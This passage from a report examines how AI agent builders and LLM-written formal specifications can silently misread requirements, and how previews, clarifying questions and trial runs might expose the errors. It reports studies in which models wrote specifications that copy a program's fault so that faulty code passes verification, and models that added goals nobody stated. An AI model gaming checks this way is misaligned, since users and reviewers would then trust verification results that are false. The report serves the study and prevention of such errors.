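For program code, researchers can test directly whether a specification follows the requirement, because they can collect programs with known faults. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 903 faulty C programs that people had written for programming contests. They gave a model each program and its requirement, without saying that the program was wrong, and asked for a specification in ACSL, a formal language for stating what C code must do. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met the specification. If the specification follows the requirement, the proof should fail for a faulty program.

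Wang and colleagues tested three models with their reasoning modes turned off:

| Result for the 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed specification | 176 | 413 | 390 |
| Faithful specification, program fails | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong specification, program fails anyway | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Specification copies the fault, program passes | 27 | 48 | 36 |
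| Specification too weak to expose the fault, program passes | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Unclear | 303 | 82 | 116 |

Each of the three models produced a valid, faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. GPT-5.5 wrote many more valid specifications than the others, but hardly any more that Wang and colleagues could confirm as faithful. The most dangerous cases, in which the faulty program passed, make up 5% of GPT-5.5's valid specifications, 13% of DeepSeek's and 17% of GPT-5.4-mini's. In most of them, the model had described what the program did instead of what it was required to do.

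The categories are approximate. Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications automatically, by running each one on up to 40 test cases, and the results agreed only moderately with human analysis of 150 specifications. They could not classify 42% of GPT-5.5's valid specifications, partly because these were more complicated, so its true share of faithful ones may be higher.

Another of their examples shows why a specification that copies the program is more likely to pass. The task is to count the cells in a diamond that starts as a single cell and grows at each step by adding all the neighbouring cells. The program, which is correct this time, uses the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it copied the formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the diamond step by step, which is closer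 to the requirement. But the verifier could not prove that this definition agrees with the formula, so the correct program failed.

The same thing happened on a larger scale. For 500 correct programs, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's specifications passed when it saw only the code, and 25.2% passed when it also saw the requirement. A tool that keeps whatever passes would therefore favour specifications that repeat the program, including its mistakes. For faulty programs, the overall share of faithful specifications rose from 25% to 29% when the models could revise them after feedback from the verifier. With GPT-5.5, however, the share peaked after the first revision and then fell.

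Wang and colleagues got better results in the same study with HoarePrompt, in which a model describes in plain language what is true at each point in a program and then judges whether the program meets its requirement. On a subset of 557 programs, GPT-5.5 recognised 87.5% of the correct programs this way and wrongly accepted 6.4% of the faulty ones. A formal specification gives stronger evidence than a model's opinion only if the specification is right.

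This is only indirect evidence about agents. Contest problems usually state exactly what the program must do, unlike the shop owner's sentence about refunds, and the program behaves the same way on every run. The models were also describing existing code, whereas a builder's specification creates the behaviour. The closest parallel is a builder that writes its own tests, as Youtu-Agent's does, and can repeat any misreading in them.

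### When a low score reflects the judge

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, concluded more favourably about meaning. They asked six models to specify 164 short programming problems in the language of Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote a valid specification for 78% of the problems, but only 28% passed every test. A specification passed if it was formally proved to accept every correct result and was not proved to accept any wrong one.

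The 28% probably understates how well the models understood the problems. Yang and colleagues also had experts write specifications for all 164 problems, and only 30% of those passed the same proofs of correct results. Far more of the expert specifications were probably correct, but the language model writing the proofs probably failed to find proofs for them. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models' main problem was Rocq's syntax, and that specifications with valid syntax were often right. This is nearly the reverse of the 2024 planning results, where the syntax was easy and most of the valid files were wrong.

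### Why there is no overall rate

| Test | Model | What it wrote | Well formed | Right | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | GPT-4o | Whole planning problems | 96.1% | 24.8% | A program that compares meaning |
| Balyo and colleagues | Six models from 2025 | Planning goals, or a refusal | All but one of 540 answers | 92–96% | Reference answers and an expert |
| Aruta and colleagues | GPT-5.4 with examples | ATL formulas | Not reported | 85.6% | Exact matching, then an LLM judge |
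| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Specifications for faulty C programs | 80.5% | 26.0% | A verifier and test cases |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Specifications for short programs | 78.0% | 28.0% | Formal proofs on test cases |

The "Right" column averages about 52%, but that average doesn't describe any actual system. The rows differ in difficulty and in how strict the judges were, and "right" can mean a correct refusal in one row and a successful proof in another. Scores vary widely even for one model on one set of requirements. GPT-5.4 scored 69% without examples and 86% with them, and the 86% fell to 63% when GPT-5.4 replaced Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that well-formed output can be nearly always right or mostly wrong. If a builder claims that its workflows are valid, customers still know very little about whether their meaning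 is right.

Also, these rates are for single requests. A workflow combines many decisions, and mistakes can build up across its conditions as they do along a chain of agents.

None of these studies measures how often silent errors occur in workflows that non-experts build for their own work. The closest figures probably come from Iyer and colleagues' contact-centre rules, where nearly every file was valid and about 80% of the conditions matched the reference exactly. But those researchers had reference answers, and exact matching may have rejected some correct conditions. Companies that sell agent builders may have better data from their customers' corrections and complaints, though that data would not include errors nobody noticed.

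The missing rate could be higher or lower than the published ones. People can correct some mistakes in a workflow before they use it, which would lower the rate. But they also leave out conditions that matter to them, and translation tests do not count those omissions as errors. Balyo and colleagues came closest to ordinary users, since people who had never used PDDL wrote many of their goals, though an expert judged whether each translation matched the written goal. The people who wrote the goals did not check whether it matched what they meant. An expert who reviewed the refund team in the same way could reasonably accept a $200 limit on each item as a reading of the owner's sentence, and nobody would ask the owner about the customer who receives $270.

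## Can an editor show the error before anything runs?

An editor can reveal some silent semantic errors before anything runs, but only if it describes what the specification will do and the author notices that this isn't what they meant. The shop owner could settle in seconds whether the $200 limit applies to each item or to each customer if the editor showed the difference. Researchers have proposed many ways to show such differences, but they have seldom tested whether people without training catch errors with them, and the most direct test was discouraging.

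A preview is anything an editor shows the author about a specification before it runs for real. The main kinds have different blind spots:

| Kind of preview | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement of the request | A misreading of the author's words | Anything that went wrong when the software wrote the specification |
| Back-translation, a plain-language description generated from the specification | Values, steps and conditions that the author did not ask for | An ambiguity that returns in the new description |
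| Links between phrases and the parts they produced | A phrase with no counterpart, or with the wrong one | Conditions the author never wrote |
| Diagram or timeline | Missing steps, absent branches, the wrong order | The meaning of the words in the boxes |
| Readable specification | Most details, if the author reads closely | Terms that look ordinary but have a technical meaning |
| Clarifying questions | Choices the author left open | What the software does with the answers |

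### Describing the request or the specification

Suppose the editor shows the owner two summaries of the refund team, one made from the owner's sentence and one made from the rule that the builder generated:

```
Owner's sentence:
  Refund customers whose orders are late,
  and check with me if it is over $200.

Restatement of the sentence:
  Customers with late orders get a refund.
  You approve any refund over $200.

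Generated rule:
  for each late item:
    if the refund for this item > 200: ask the owner

Back-translation of the rule:
  The policy agent looks at each late item separately.
  It asks you only if the refund for that item is over $200.
```

The restatement is a fair summary of the sentence, but the software wrote it without using the rule. It would be the same if the rule compared $200 with the customer's total, or if the builder had left the rule out, so the owner's approval of it is no evidence that the rule is right. The back-translation, however, changes whenever the rule does. Here, the words "each late item separately" give the owner a chance to object.

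A restatement is still useful if the builder works from it, as AIAP does with its marked-up prompt, because the author can correct a misreading before the builder acts on it. But the author also needs to check the specification itself.

Back-translation can fail too. A shorter description of the same rule would be "The policy agent asks you about refunds over $200." This is true and comes from the rule, but it is as ambiguous as the owner's sentence, so the owner will probably read it the way they meant the original. The more natural a description sounds, the more likely this is, because people leave out of everyday sentences whatever they expect the reader to fill in.

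A description can also hide an error. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six language models translate 15 software requirements into linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for stating how facts change over time. Unlike ATL, LTL does not state which agents can bring those facts about. One requirement allows a manual override except under two named conditions. GPT-5 mini produced a formula that means "whenever automatic mode is on and neither condition holds, the override is permitted at the next step". The formula doesn't restrict the override when one of the conditions holds, so a system that always permitted it would satisfy the formula. Only 5 of the 30 formulas for this requirement were right, and Newcomb and Ochoa warn that the wrong ones can look plausible.

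Even an accurate back-translation might not expose this mistake. Suppose the owner wants refunds "except while a fraud check is open", and the editor describes the resulting rule as "When no fraud check is open, the payment agent may pay." Most readers would conclude that the agent may not pay during a fraud check, because people often hear "if" or "when" as "only if". A fixed workflow might still be safe, since it does only what it lists. But an agent that chooses its own actions could pay during a fraud check without breaking the rule. To expose the mistake, the description would have to mention the case the rule leaves out: "While a fraud check is open, nothing stops the agent from paying."

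### Can people spot a wrong specification?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested 62 adults, 49 of whom were not familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. Participants saw the starting position in a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for one team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether the specification allowed a losing plan or allowed no plan at all.

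After practising with feedback, each participant judged 30 specifications. Some appeared as formulas in signal temporal logic, some as decision trees, and some as English with one condition per line, indented to show how the conditions fitted together. The English was strictly a back-translation, because it replaced the formula's symbols with words.

Participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly on average, and the format made no significant difference. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved all of them without reading would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval, so they tended to be right about valid specifications and wrong about those that allowed the team to lose. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were particularly prone to overconfidence.

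The participants' task was harder than checking a refund rule in one respect, because they had to think through every plan that a specification allowed, whereas the owner has to recognise what they want. But participants knew that some of the specifications were wrong, had practised, and earned money for each correct answer. An owner who has just watched a tool produce a tidy workflow has less reason to look for mistakes.

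A familiar subject may also help less than one would hope. Siu and colleagues cite experiments by Vinter and colleagues in which even computer scientists trained in a formal language fell back on everyday reasoning habits when the formulas referred to real-world things. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as understandable to people. None of the papers had tested the specifications it produced on anyone except its authors.

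### Restating the code

A better back-translation might do more than a literal one. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, built one for people who analyse data in spreadsheets. The user types a request, a language model writes Python code that the user never sees, and the editor shows the result and a list of steps generated from the code. The user can edit the steps and submit them as a new request. This method, called "grounded abstraction matching", is mainly meant to teach people how much detail the model needs in a request, by showing them a wording that should produce the same code again.

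A fixed program writes the steps by analysing the code, working out whether each part refers to a column, a number or a piece of text, and filling in a standard phrase for each operation. In one example, a journalist asks for the average length of each astronaut's missions. The generated code divides the astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS", a label for space-shuttle flights, appears in the list of missions. Some cells come out blank, and the step "column Space Flight (hr) divided by count 'STS' from column Missions" shows why. The journalist changes the step to count the commas in the list and add one.

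Since the program works from the code, it cannot simply repeat the user's request back to them. It covered only part of Python and one data library, and in the study it failed on 13 of 159 queries. Agent specifications are harder to describe this way because they usually consist partly of prompts rather than code. A program could describe a line that compares a refund with $200, but it could not list what a model will do after reading a paragraph about the shop's refund policy.

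When Liu and colleagues submitted the steps as new requests, the output matched the original about 85% of the time. An author who corrects one step and resubmits the whole list could therefore change something else by accident. AgentBuilder has the same risk when it converts text to a diagram and back. The 85% figure comes from Codex, an early code-writing model, and current models would probably do better.

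A test of the approach split 24 people into two groups of 12. One group saw the steps, and the other used an editor that gave general advice, such as breaking a task into parts and stating what kind of result to expect. Everyone finished all three tasks. The group with the steps took about 33 minutes and the other group about 28, but there were no statistically significant differences in time, number of queries, workload or usability ratings.

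Seeing the steps helped people recover from failures. One task was to count how often the city of New Orleans had won the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. The model sometimes counted the games that New Orleans had hosted instead. That would produce a believable number, but the steps showed that it was using the column "Host City". One participant, Liu and colleagues' example of a user with little or no programming experience, saw this "immediately" and redirected the model to the column of winners. People who saw the steps also recognised and built on partly correct answers more often, 19 times compared with 7 in the other group.

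This is encouraging evidence that a description made from the code can expose a wrong choice of data. It doesn't show how many errors people still missed. Participants decided for themselves when they had finished, and only 3 of the 24 had little or no programming experience. They also saw the steps next to a result, where something like a column with blank cells could make them suspicious. The owner of the refund team would have no such clue until the agents had processed some orders.

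### Linking each phrase to what it became

An editor can also show which words each part of the specification came from. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) does this for LTL. It prompts a language model for a formula and for sub-translations, each pairing a phrase from the sentence with a fragment of the formula. It repeats the prompt several times, shows the most common version with a confidence score, and offers the alternatives in a menu. The user can add, edit or delete pairs, and the model then writes a new formula that takes the changes into account.

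In the following example, "a" and "b" stand for any two facts, G means "at every moment", X means "at the next step", and the vertical bar means "or":

```
Sentence:
  Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps.

First translation:
  G (a -> X X b)         b holds two steps later

What the author meant:
  G (a -> (b | X b))     b holds now or one step later
```

The same confusion could arise if the owner wanted customers to get an answer "in the next two days" and the agent waited two days before writing. To correct the formula, the user finds the phrase "b must hold in the next two steps", changes its fragment to "b | X b", and runs the translation again, without having to attend to the rest of the sentence.

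Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult for a language model. The tool translated 16 correctly at first, and Cosler and colleagues raised this to 31 with at most three rounds of corrections per sentence. They knew what the experts had meant and could write the missing fragments, so the result shows that the method makes errors easy to repair once somebody has found them. They did not test whether people without training could find the errors.

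Aruta and colleagues raise a related objection in their work on ATL. They accept that checking a translation piece by piece can be valuable, but argue that it requires users to already know how formulas combine. They direct this criticism at a tool by Fuggitti and Chakraborti, but it applies at least as well to nl2spec. The menu spares users some writing, but they still have to choose between pieces of logic, and someone who doesn't know what "X X b" means cannot tell that it is wrong.

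The tool from Aruta and colleagues is for people with no training in logic. They type a requirement into VITAMIN, a model checker for multi-agent systems, and VITAMIN tests the resulting formula if it is well formed. But the evaluation did not measure whether such users could spot a formula with the wrong meaning.

Links could still help the shop owner if both sides were in plain language. For example, if a repair had removed "in parallel" from the mission with two trucks, the editor could highlight the phrase because it would no longer have a counterpart. This would work only if the links were complete, and Cosler and colleagues note that theirs are not exhaustive. The $200 fault would be harder to see, because a link from "over $200" to a comparison with 200 looks right whether the rule compares the refund for one item or for the whole order.

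### Explanations, timelines and readable text

Newcomb and Ochoa address readers who cannot follow a formula at all. They had each model explain its translation in a paragraph or two, matching phrases in the requirement to parts of the formula. They found the explanations particularly helpful for difficult formulas. But the model writes the explanation in the same answer as the formula and can draw on the requirement, so the explanation may partly describe what the formula was supposed to mean. The reader could then mistake a restatement of the requirement for a translation of the formula back into plain language.

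Newcomb and Ochoa say explanations may not be enough and recommend adding ltl2timeline, a program that draws an LTL formula as a timeline. A timeline should make the difference between "within two steps" and "two steps later" easy to see. It would probably help less with the manual override, where the reader would have to notice that a restriction is missing. Newcomb and Ochoa judged the 450 formulas in their study by hand. They conclude that the explanations made the formulas easier to understand, but they tested neither the explanations nor the timelines on people who cannot read temporal logic.

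Workflow diagrams have similar strengths and weaknesses. In a diagram of the refund team, the box where the policy agent asks the owner should have one arrow for each possible outcome. If there are arrows for "agrees" and "refuses" but none for "no answer", the gap is easier to see than in a paragraph. But if the platform automatically moves on after a day, the diagram may not show that. And a box labelled "Check refund limit" looks the same whichever amount the agent checks.

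If the specification language is readable, the author can inspect the specification itself. The *AgentSPEX* editor shows a workflow as a flowchart and as structured text side by side, and a change to one appears immediately in the other. The text also shows what each part of the workflow receives, because instructions refer to earlier results by name. An owner who read it closely could see that the policy agent gets the order number and the price but not the customer's message, a fault that is otherwise hard to find.

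Some words that look plain have technical meanings. In AgentSPEX, a "task" starts a new conversation with the model, while a "step" continues an existing one and keeps its history. Swapping the two would change the information an agent has when it makes a decision, but the text would still read smoothly.

Twenty-three people, nearly all of whom had programmed before, generally found AgentSPEX more readable than LangGraph, though most preferred LangGraph for complex workflows. They were not asked to find a mistake in either, and people can like a format without reading it correctly.

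### Asking about the author's aims

All the previews so far depend on the author noticing a problem. A tool that builds the system can instead ask the author about a choice before making it. *ChainBuddy* (Zhang and Arawjo, 2025) tested an assistant that builds workflows for comparing prompts and language models. The user describes an aim, and the assistant asks up to three questions about the goal, the requirements and anything that seems unclear. The user answers as many as they like, continues the conversation if necessary, and clicks a button to generate the workflow.

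Twelve people, ten of them from computer science or engineering, did one task with the assistant and another without it. Each task was to build a workflow to help them find the best prompt, either for making emails more professional or for turning long texts into tweets. With the assistant, participants felt more confident and found the work less mentally demanding. They rated their own success about the same with or without it.

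Two independent experts disagreed. They rated each workflow without knowing whether its author had had help, and overall they gave the assisted workflows significantly higher scores. About two-thirds of the workflows built without the assistant left out the comparison of two prompts that the instructions had asked for. Their authors evidently didn't realise how much was missing. The study is small, but it is a good reason to distrust evaluations of agent builders that rely on users' opinions of their own work.

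The questions may not be the reason the workflows were better, since the assistant also built the workflows. In a separate test, Zhang and Arawjo skipped the questions and gave the assistant 27 requests written to suit its abilities. Experts rated the results 4.09 out of 5 on average. Still, participants valued the questions, and one said they "made me rethink the problem".

Asking first did not remove the need to check afterwards. In one case, the assistant built a workflow that failed to compare two prompts, and the participant did not notice. Eight of the 12 participants made only small changes to what the assistant gave them.

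### Can a model find a goal that nobody stated?

ChainBuddy's users could describe what they wanted when asked. Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether models could identify goals that a person had assumed and never mentioned. They generated planning problems in which the software had only some of the facts in the person's true goal. They gave the models this partial goal, the person's mistaken beliefs about the starting situation, and the plan the person expected the software to carry out, then asked them to name every fact in the true goal.

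In the first experiment, the researchers asked the models to answer directly, so the fact that none of them asked a question is weak evidence of how they would behave in a conversation. In the second, the researchers told the models to ask questions first, and another language model that knew the true goal answered in the person's place. The table shows how often two of the models named the whole goal without adding anything to it when the final request had the same wording in both experiments.

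| Planning problem | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Making and serving snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivering packages | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Exploring with rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Taking images from satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Questions helped a great deal with stacking blocks, but Qwen did worse on the other four kinds of problem. The results also depended on how the final prompt was worded. With a different one, questions helped Gemma on all five kinds of problem and Qwen on three.

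One reason for the losses is that the models inferred too much from the answers. The share of responses containing goals the person did not have rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. Similarly, a refund builder might ask whether customers should hear about delays, then also give every customer a discount code.

The simulated person often listed the hidden goals outright, which should have made the task easy, but it sometimes added false statements. A real shop owner would rarely recite every condition, and could also misunderstand a question and answer it wrongly. Both models in the table are mid-sized and open, so the strongest models of late 2026 would presumably do better. Even so, a builder that asks more questions may not understand its user better.

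The most useful questions are probably about a specific mismatch. In one of the rover problems, the person's plan included calibrating equipment for a certain target, so a model generated a question about whether the person wanted an image of it. This is much easier to answer than "What are your goals?" because the person only has to confirm or deny one thing.

### How much should a builder ask?

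Zhang and Arawjo first tried an assistant that kept asking questions until the user stopped it. People in early trials found it slow and stressful, and felt they had to answer every question. Zhang and Arawjo responded with the three-question form, but in four cases participants still spent about five minutes or more of a 12-minute task talking to the assistant. Overall, participants did not finish significantly faster with the assistant than without it.

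Four participants wanted a limit on the number of rounds, or a sign that the assistant knew enough. One worried that after too many questions "you start contradicting yourself". Another thought that too much detail would make the result rigid.

The one sentence describing the refund team could easily prompt seven or more questions, from what makes an order late to what should happen if the shop has already sent a replacement. An owner who gets tired of answering may start clicking whatever is quickest.

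Ranking the questions by how much harm a wrong guess could do would make more sense. The builder can pick nine in the morning, show the time, and let an owner who prefers noon change it later. A wrong guess about approval could send out money that the shop will not get back, so that question is worth interrupting the owner for.

It also helps to ask about a specific case rather than the rule itself. To answer "Does the limit apply per item or per customer?", the owner has to think about how the rule works. If the editor asks "A customer has three late items at $90 each. Should the agents pay the $270 or ask you first?", the owner only has to make a decision about the shop. This question also gives the owner nothing to approve out of habit, which should reduce the bias that Siu and colleagues found.

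To write that question, the software has to detect that the sentence has two readings. Aruta and colleagues' rule that a translator must return every legitimate reading would help, because an editor with two formulas could search for a case where their results differ and ask about it. The rule would not help with the replacement parcels, because the owner never mentioned them and there are no two readings to compare. A builder could still ask about replacements because other shops have such a rule, but it would have to pick that rule from dozens that might matter just as much.

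## Can trial runs reveal the error?

A trial run can reveal an error that every preview has missed, because it shows what the agents do with an order. But the author has to try a case where the fault changes the result, and recognise that the result is wrong. People often test too few cases to hit the fault, and sometimes they haven't decided what the right result would be.

### What a trial run adds to a preview

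A preview can show the shop owner that the policy agent sets refunds according to the shop's policy, but not how much it will refund a customer who paid partly with a gift card, because a model decides that during the run. A trial run produces an actual amount. It also tests the connections, so the owner may discover that the order system supplies the carrier's latest estimate instead of the promised date. And the owner can judge a result like "the agents paid one customer $270 without asking" more easily than the rule that led to it.

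Trial runs usually take place in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system in which payments and emails don't reach anyone. The copy can behave differently from the real system. For example, a simulated payment service might accept a $300 refund that the real one would reject. A two-minute trial also cannot show what the agents do when the owner hasn't answered for a day, unless the sandbox lets the owner move the clock forward.

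### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the $200 fault affects 2% of refund cases, because few customers have several late items at once. A single case picked at random then has a 98% chance of looking fine. The chance of missing the fault shrinks with every further trial, but slowly:

```
chance of missing the fault
   = (1 - share of cases affected) ^ number of trials

 20 trials:   0.98 ^ 20   =  0.67
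149 trials:   0.98 ^ 149  =  0.049
```

After 20 trials, the owner would still have missed the fault about 67% of the time. They would need about 149 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Rarer faults take many more:

| Share of cases affected | Chance of missing it in 5 trials | In 20 trials | In 100 trials | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 12% | Under 0.01% | 29 |
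| 2% | 90% | 67% | 13% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 98% | 90% | 61% | 598 |

By the same formula, if 20 random trials all go well, the owner can be 95% confident only that the fault affects less than about 14% of cases. A shop that makes 50 refunds a week could still get six or seven of them wrong.

These figures are also correct only if the trials are a random sample of real cases, a faulty case goes wrong every time, and the owner always notices, and none of these conditions is likely to hold. People tend to invent ordinary cases, which won't expose this fault however many they try. A model may also misread a rule on some runs and follow it on others. If it goes wrong only half the time, a fault that could affect 2% of cases shows up in 1% of trials, and the owner needs 299 trials. The owner needs the same number if the fault occurs every time but they overlook half of the wrong results.

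A well-chosen case needs far fewer runs. If ordinary code applies the rule, a single run with one customer who has three late items at $90 each reveals the fault. The best cases lie at the boundary where the agents should change what they do. For a limit of "over $200", the owner can try refunds of $199, $200 and $201, which also show whether exactly $200 counts. If a model applies the rule, the owner should repeat each case, but a few repeats are usually enough. A fault that appears half the time has only about a 3% chance of not appearing in five runs of the right case.

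Lubenheimer's *Build Your Own Agent with the Custom Agent Designer* (2026), a practitioner's guide to one of Microsoft's tools, gives similar advice. Whoever writes a rule should ask how it could be misread, then test for that misreading. If the rule is "if the customer doesn't exist, ask for assistance; do not create one", the test is to send the agent an order from an unknown customer. This helps people who can imagine the misreading, but the owner who wrote "if it is over $200" knew what "it" meant and probably never noticed that the word could mean anything else.

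Random trials are a poor way to check one particular rule, but they are still worth running because they can expose faults that nobody suspected.

### Letting the editor choose the case

An editor could look for the revealing case itself. It would need at least two readings of the instruction, each written as a rule that can run, and a way to generate sample orders. It could then apply every rule to the same orders, keep the orders on which the results differ, and show the author the simplest one. For the refund request, assuming that the shop refunds the full price of each late item, it might produce this:

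```
"Check with me if it is over $200"

Reading A:  the refund for one item is over $200
Reading B:  the customer's total refund is over $200
Reading C:  the whole order cost over $200

Sample order                            A      B      C
One $250 item, which is late            ask    ask    ask
Two $150 items, both late               pay    ask    ask
A $300 order, with one $40 item late    pay    pay    ask
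```

The owner would probably try the order for a single $250 item without prompting, but it cannot distinguish between the readings. The order with two late items at $150 can narrow them down. If the owner wants the agents to pay, only reading A fits. If the owner wants them to ask, B and C both remain possible, and the $300 order distinguishes between them.

An editor can also work out which cases to try. Any single refund over $200 pushes the customer's total over $200, so A and B can differ only when every late item costs $200 or less and the total is over $200. Random trials might take hundreds of orders to reach such a case. Even with several readings, an editor may need only a few questions, because a well-chosen case can rule out about half of the readings. Three cases can be enough to separate eight readings.

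This works best when the readings are formulas or code. If they are paragraphs in a prompt, the editor would have to run each version several times to separate the effects of wording from random variation. The right reading must also be among the candidates. If a model misreads the instruction the same way every time, as Richter and Papadakis found can happen, the editor has no differing readings to ask about.

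### Who knows the right answer?

A test needs something that can tell a right result from a wrong one, which software testers call an oracle. For the refund team, the oracle is the owner, who can usually say at once whether a customer should get $270. For an agent that summarises market research, the author may be unable to check the summary without redoing the research.

Researchers met this problem in spreadsheets long before language models, because millions of people write formulas without thinking of themselves as programmers. Around 2000, Margaret Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and their colleagues developed a method called "What You See Is What You Test". When users see a value they believe is correct, they tick it, and the software marks the links between formulas that contributed to that value as tested. Cell borders change from red to blue as users test more of these links, so users can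 see which cells need more testing.

In an experiment published in 2000, Rothermel, Cook, Burnett and colleagues had computer science students test spreadsheets, some students with the ticks and colours and some without. Those who had them tested more thoroughly and efficiently and were less overconfident, although nobody had taught them the theory behind the colours. Office workers might have behaved differently, but the result suggests that an editor can improve people's testing even if they haven't been trained to test.

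Agent builders could borrow the idea by colouring red every workflow arrow that no trial has followed. The owner of the refund team would then see that they had never tested what happens when they refuse a refund. But the colours show only how much of the specification the user has tested, and a border turns blue even if the user ticks a wrong value. Trial refunds of $40 and $250 would together follow both branches of the $200 rule, so the rule would look fully tested even if nobody had tried three items at $90 each. The colours also can't reveal a condition that the author forgot, because it has no arrow.

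*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that the oracle itself can change during testing. The paper introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's answers. EvalGen uses GPT-4 to suggest criteria, which the user can edit, and to write several possible checks for each one, either as code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user grades sample answers as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen then keeps the check that agrees best with the user's grades.

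Nine people who had already built products or company systems with language models used the tool for up to 40 minutes. They started with a prompt for picking out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. As they graded the answers, five of the nine added new criteria or reinterpreted old ones, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Two of the five first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun but, after seeing more answers, wanted to require this of only most entities. Participants were therefore working out their criteria through the same grading that the criteria were meant to guide.

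Participants also interpreted one criterion in two ways. The prompt prohibited extracting hashtags as entities. One participant took this to mean that the answer should leave out Nike if the tweet mentioned it only as "#Nike". Another wanted Nike in the answer, but without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the "#" character. This check matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. More grading would not have helped, because all the candidate checks shared that interpretation. A test can therefore contain a silent semantic error, just as a specification can.

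It isn't always clear whether people who change their criteria are learning what they want or getting used to what the software does. An owner who watches the agents pay $270 without asking might realise they don't mind, or might let it pass because the rest of the run looked good. Writing down the expected result before each trial would help, because any change of mind would then have to be deliberate.

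Grading early seems to help too. The two participants who graded some answers before choosing any criteria found it very useful, and one who had not thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. All nine participants were specialists working on someone else's task. A shop owner who has handled refunds for years probably has steadier views about refunds than they did, but perhaps not about how an apology should sound.

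### Testing without an answer key

Forecasting is a harder case, because nobody knows the right answer until the event has happened. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 people whose forecasting bots had won prizes in recent tournaments. The bots research questions about future events and submit probabilities without human help. Most builders worked in software and 12 had coded before, although five reported only six months of programming experience.

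The builders most often tested a bot by reading what it produced. They read a lot while building it, and later mostly when a prediction looked odd. Only two described backtesting, which means running the bot on past questions and scoring the results. One of them used 30 to 100 questions at about $1 each and still found the scores "really noisy". Another builder, who tested on 17 questions, also found the scores noisy.

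Comparing two versions of an agent has the same problem. An agent that is right 80% of the time will get between 11 and 16 of 17 cases right in about 94% of tests, just by chance. If the owner rewrites a prompt and the score rises from 12 to 14, the new prompt may be no better.

Backtesting can also leak the answer. A bot that searches the web for background on a past question may find an article that reports the outcome. One builder restricted the bot to archived pages, but some articles had changed after their supposed date, and the later versions contained hints about the outcome.

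Some of the faults that builders described were silent semantic errors. One bot, asked whether Google's share price would go above a certain level, was almost certain that it would because the price had been above that level before. In another bot, a bug sometimes overwrote part of the prompt with the wrong text. The models still produced a forecast, which was probably much worse than usual but did not look broken. Repairs caused trouble too. When the same builder changed the prompt for combining several forecasts, the model instead made a new forecast without the research, which was much worse than the forecasts it should have combined.

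Builders also added complexity that did not help. One combined 54 predictions for each question, and another weighted eight predictions by adjusted confidence scores, but both bots were among the less competitive. A third builder used two or three times as much computing without a matching gain. One of the best performers said that fancy additions always did worse than leaving the model alone. But several of the strongest bots included extra parts, such as a fact-checking step, so simplicity does not explain their success. Noisy tests probably contribute, since a builder who cannot measure a small improvement has little reason to remove a part that seems clever.

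These builders could write code, competed for a share of $50,000, and eventually got an objective score. If they tested piecemeal, people with less time and no score probably do too. Dhawka and colleagues can't confirm this, because they interviewed only prize-winners and had no comparison group. The builders also had good reasons for testing so little, and some of those reasons don't apply to a shop. A forecaster who gives events a 70% chance should be wrong about three times in ten, so one bad result proves almost nothing, whereas a single unapproved refund of $270 is enough to prove that the shop's rule is wrong.

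### What current products offer

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets authors save a set of test cases and run them together. According to Microsoft, authors can grade the responses by exact match, keywords, similarity in meaning to an expected answer, general quality, or which capabilities the agent used. They can combine several methods in one run, and the results appear in a table with a row for each test. Authors can also compare versions of an agent side by side, which should make it easier to spot a fix that broke something else.

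The grading methods address different problems. Exact match works only if the author already knows the right answer. A grade for general quality doesn't require that, but a clear, polite message announcing the wrong refund might score well. For the refund team, the most useful method is probably checking which capabilities the agent used, because the owner cares more about whether the agent asked before paying than about how it worded the email.

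Authors can also write their own graders without code. Microsoft's *Custom graders in Copilot Studio* tells them to describe the required behaviour precisely in ordinary language, including what the agent must not do and how to treat ambiguous cases, and to define labels that count as a pass or a fail. If an owner reused their original sentence, the test would have the same ambiguity, and the grader might pass the agents that paid $270. An LLM judge can also make mistakes even when the instructions are clear.

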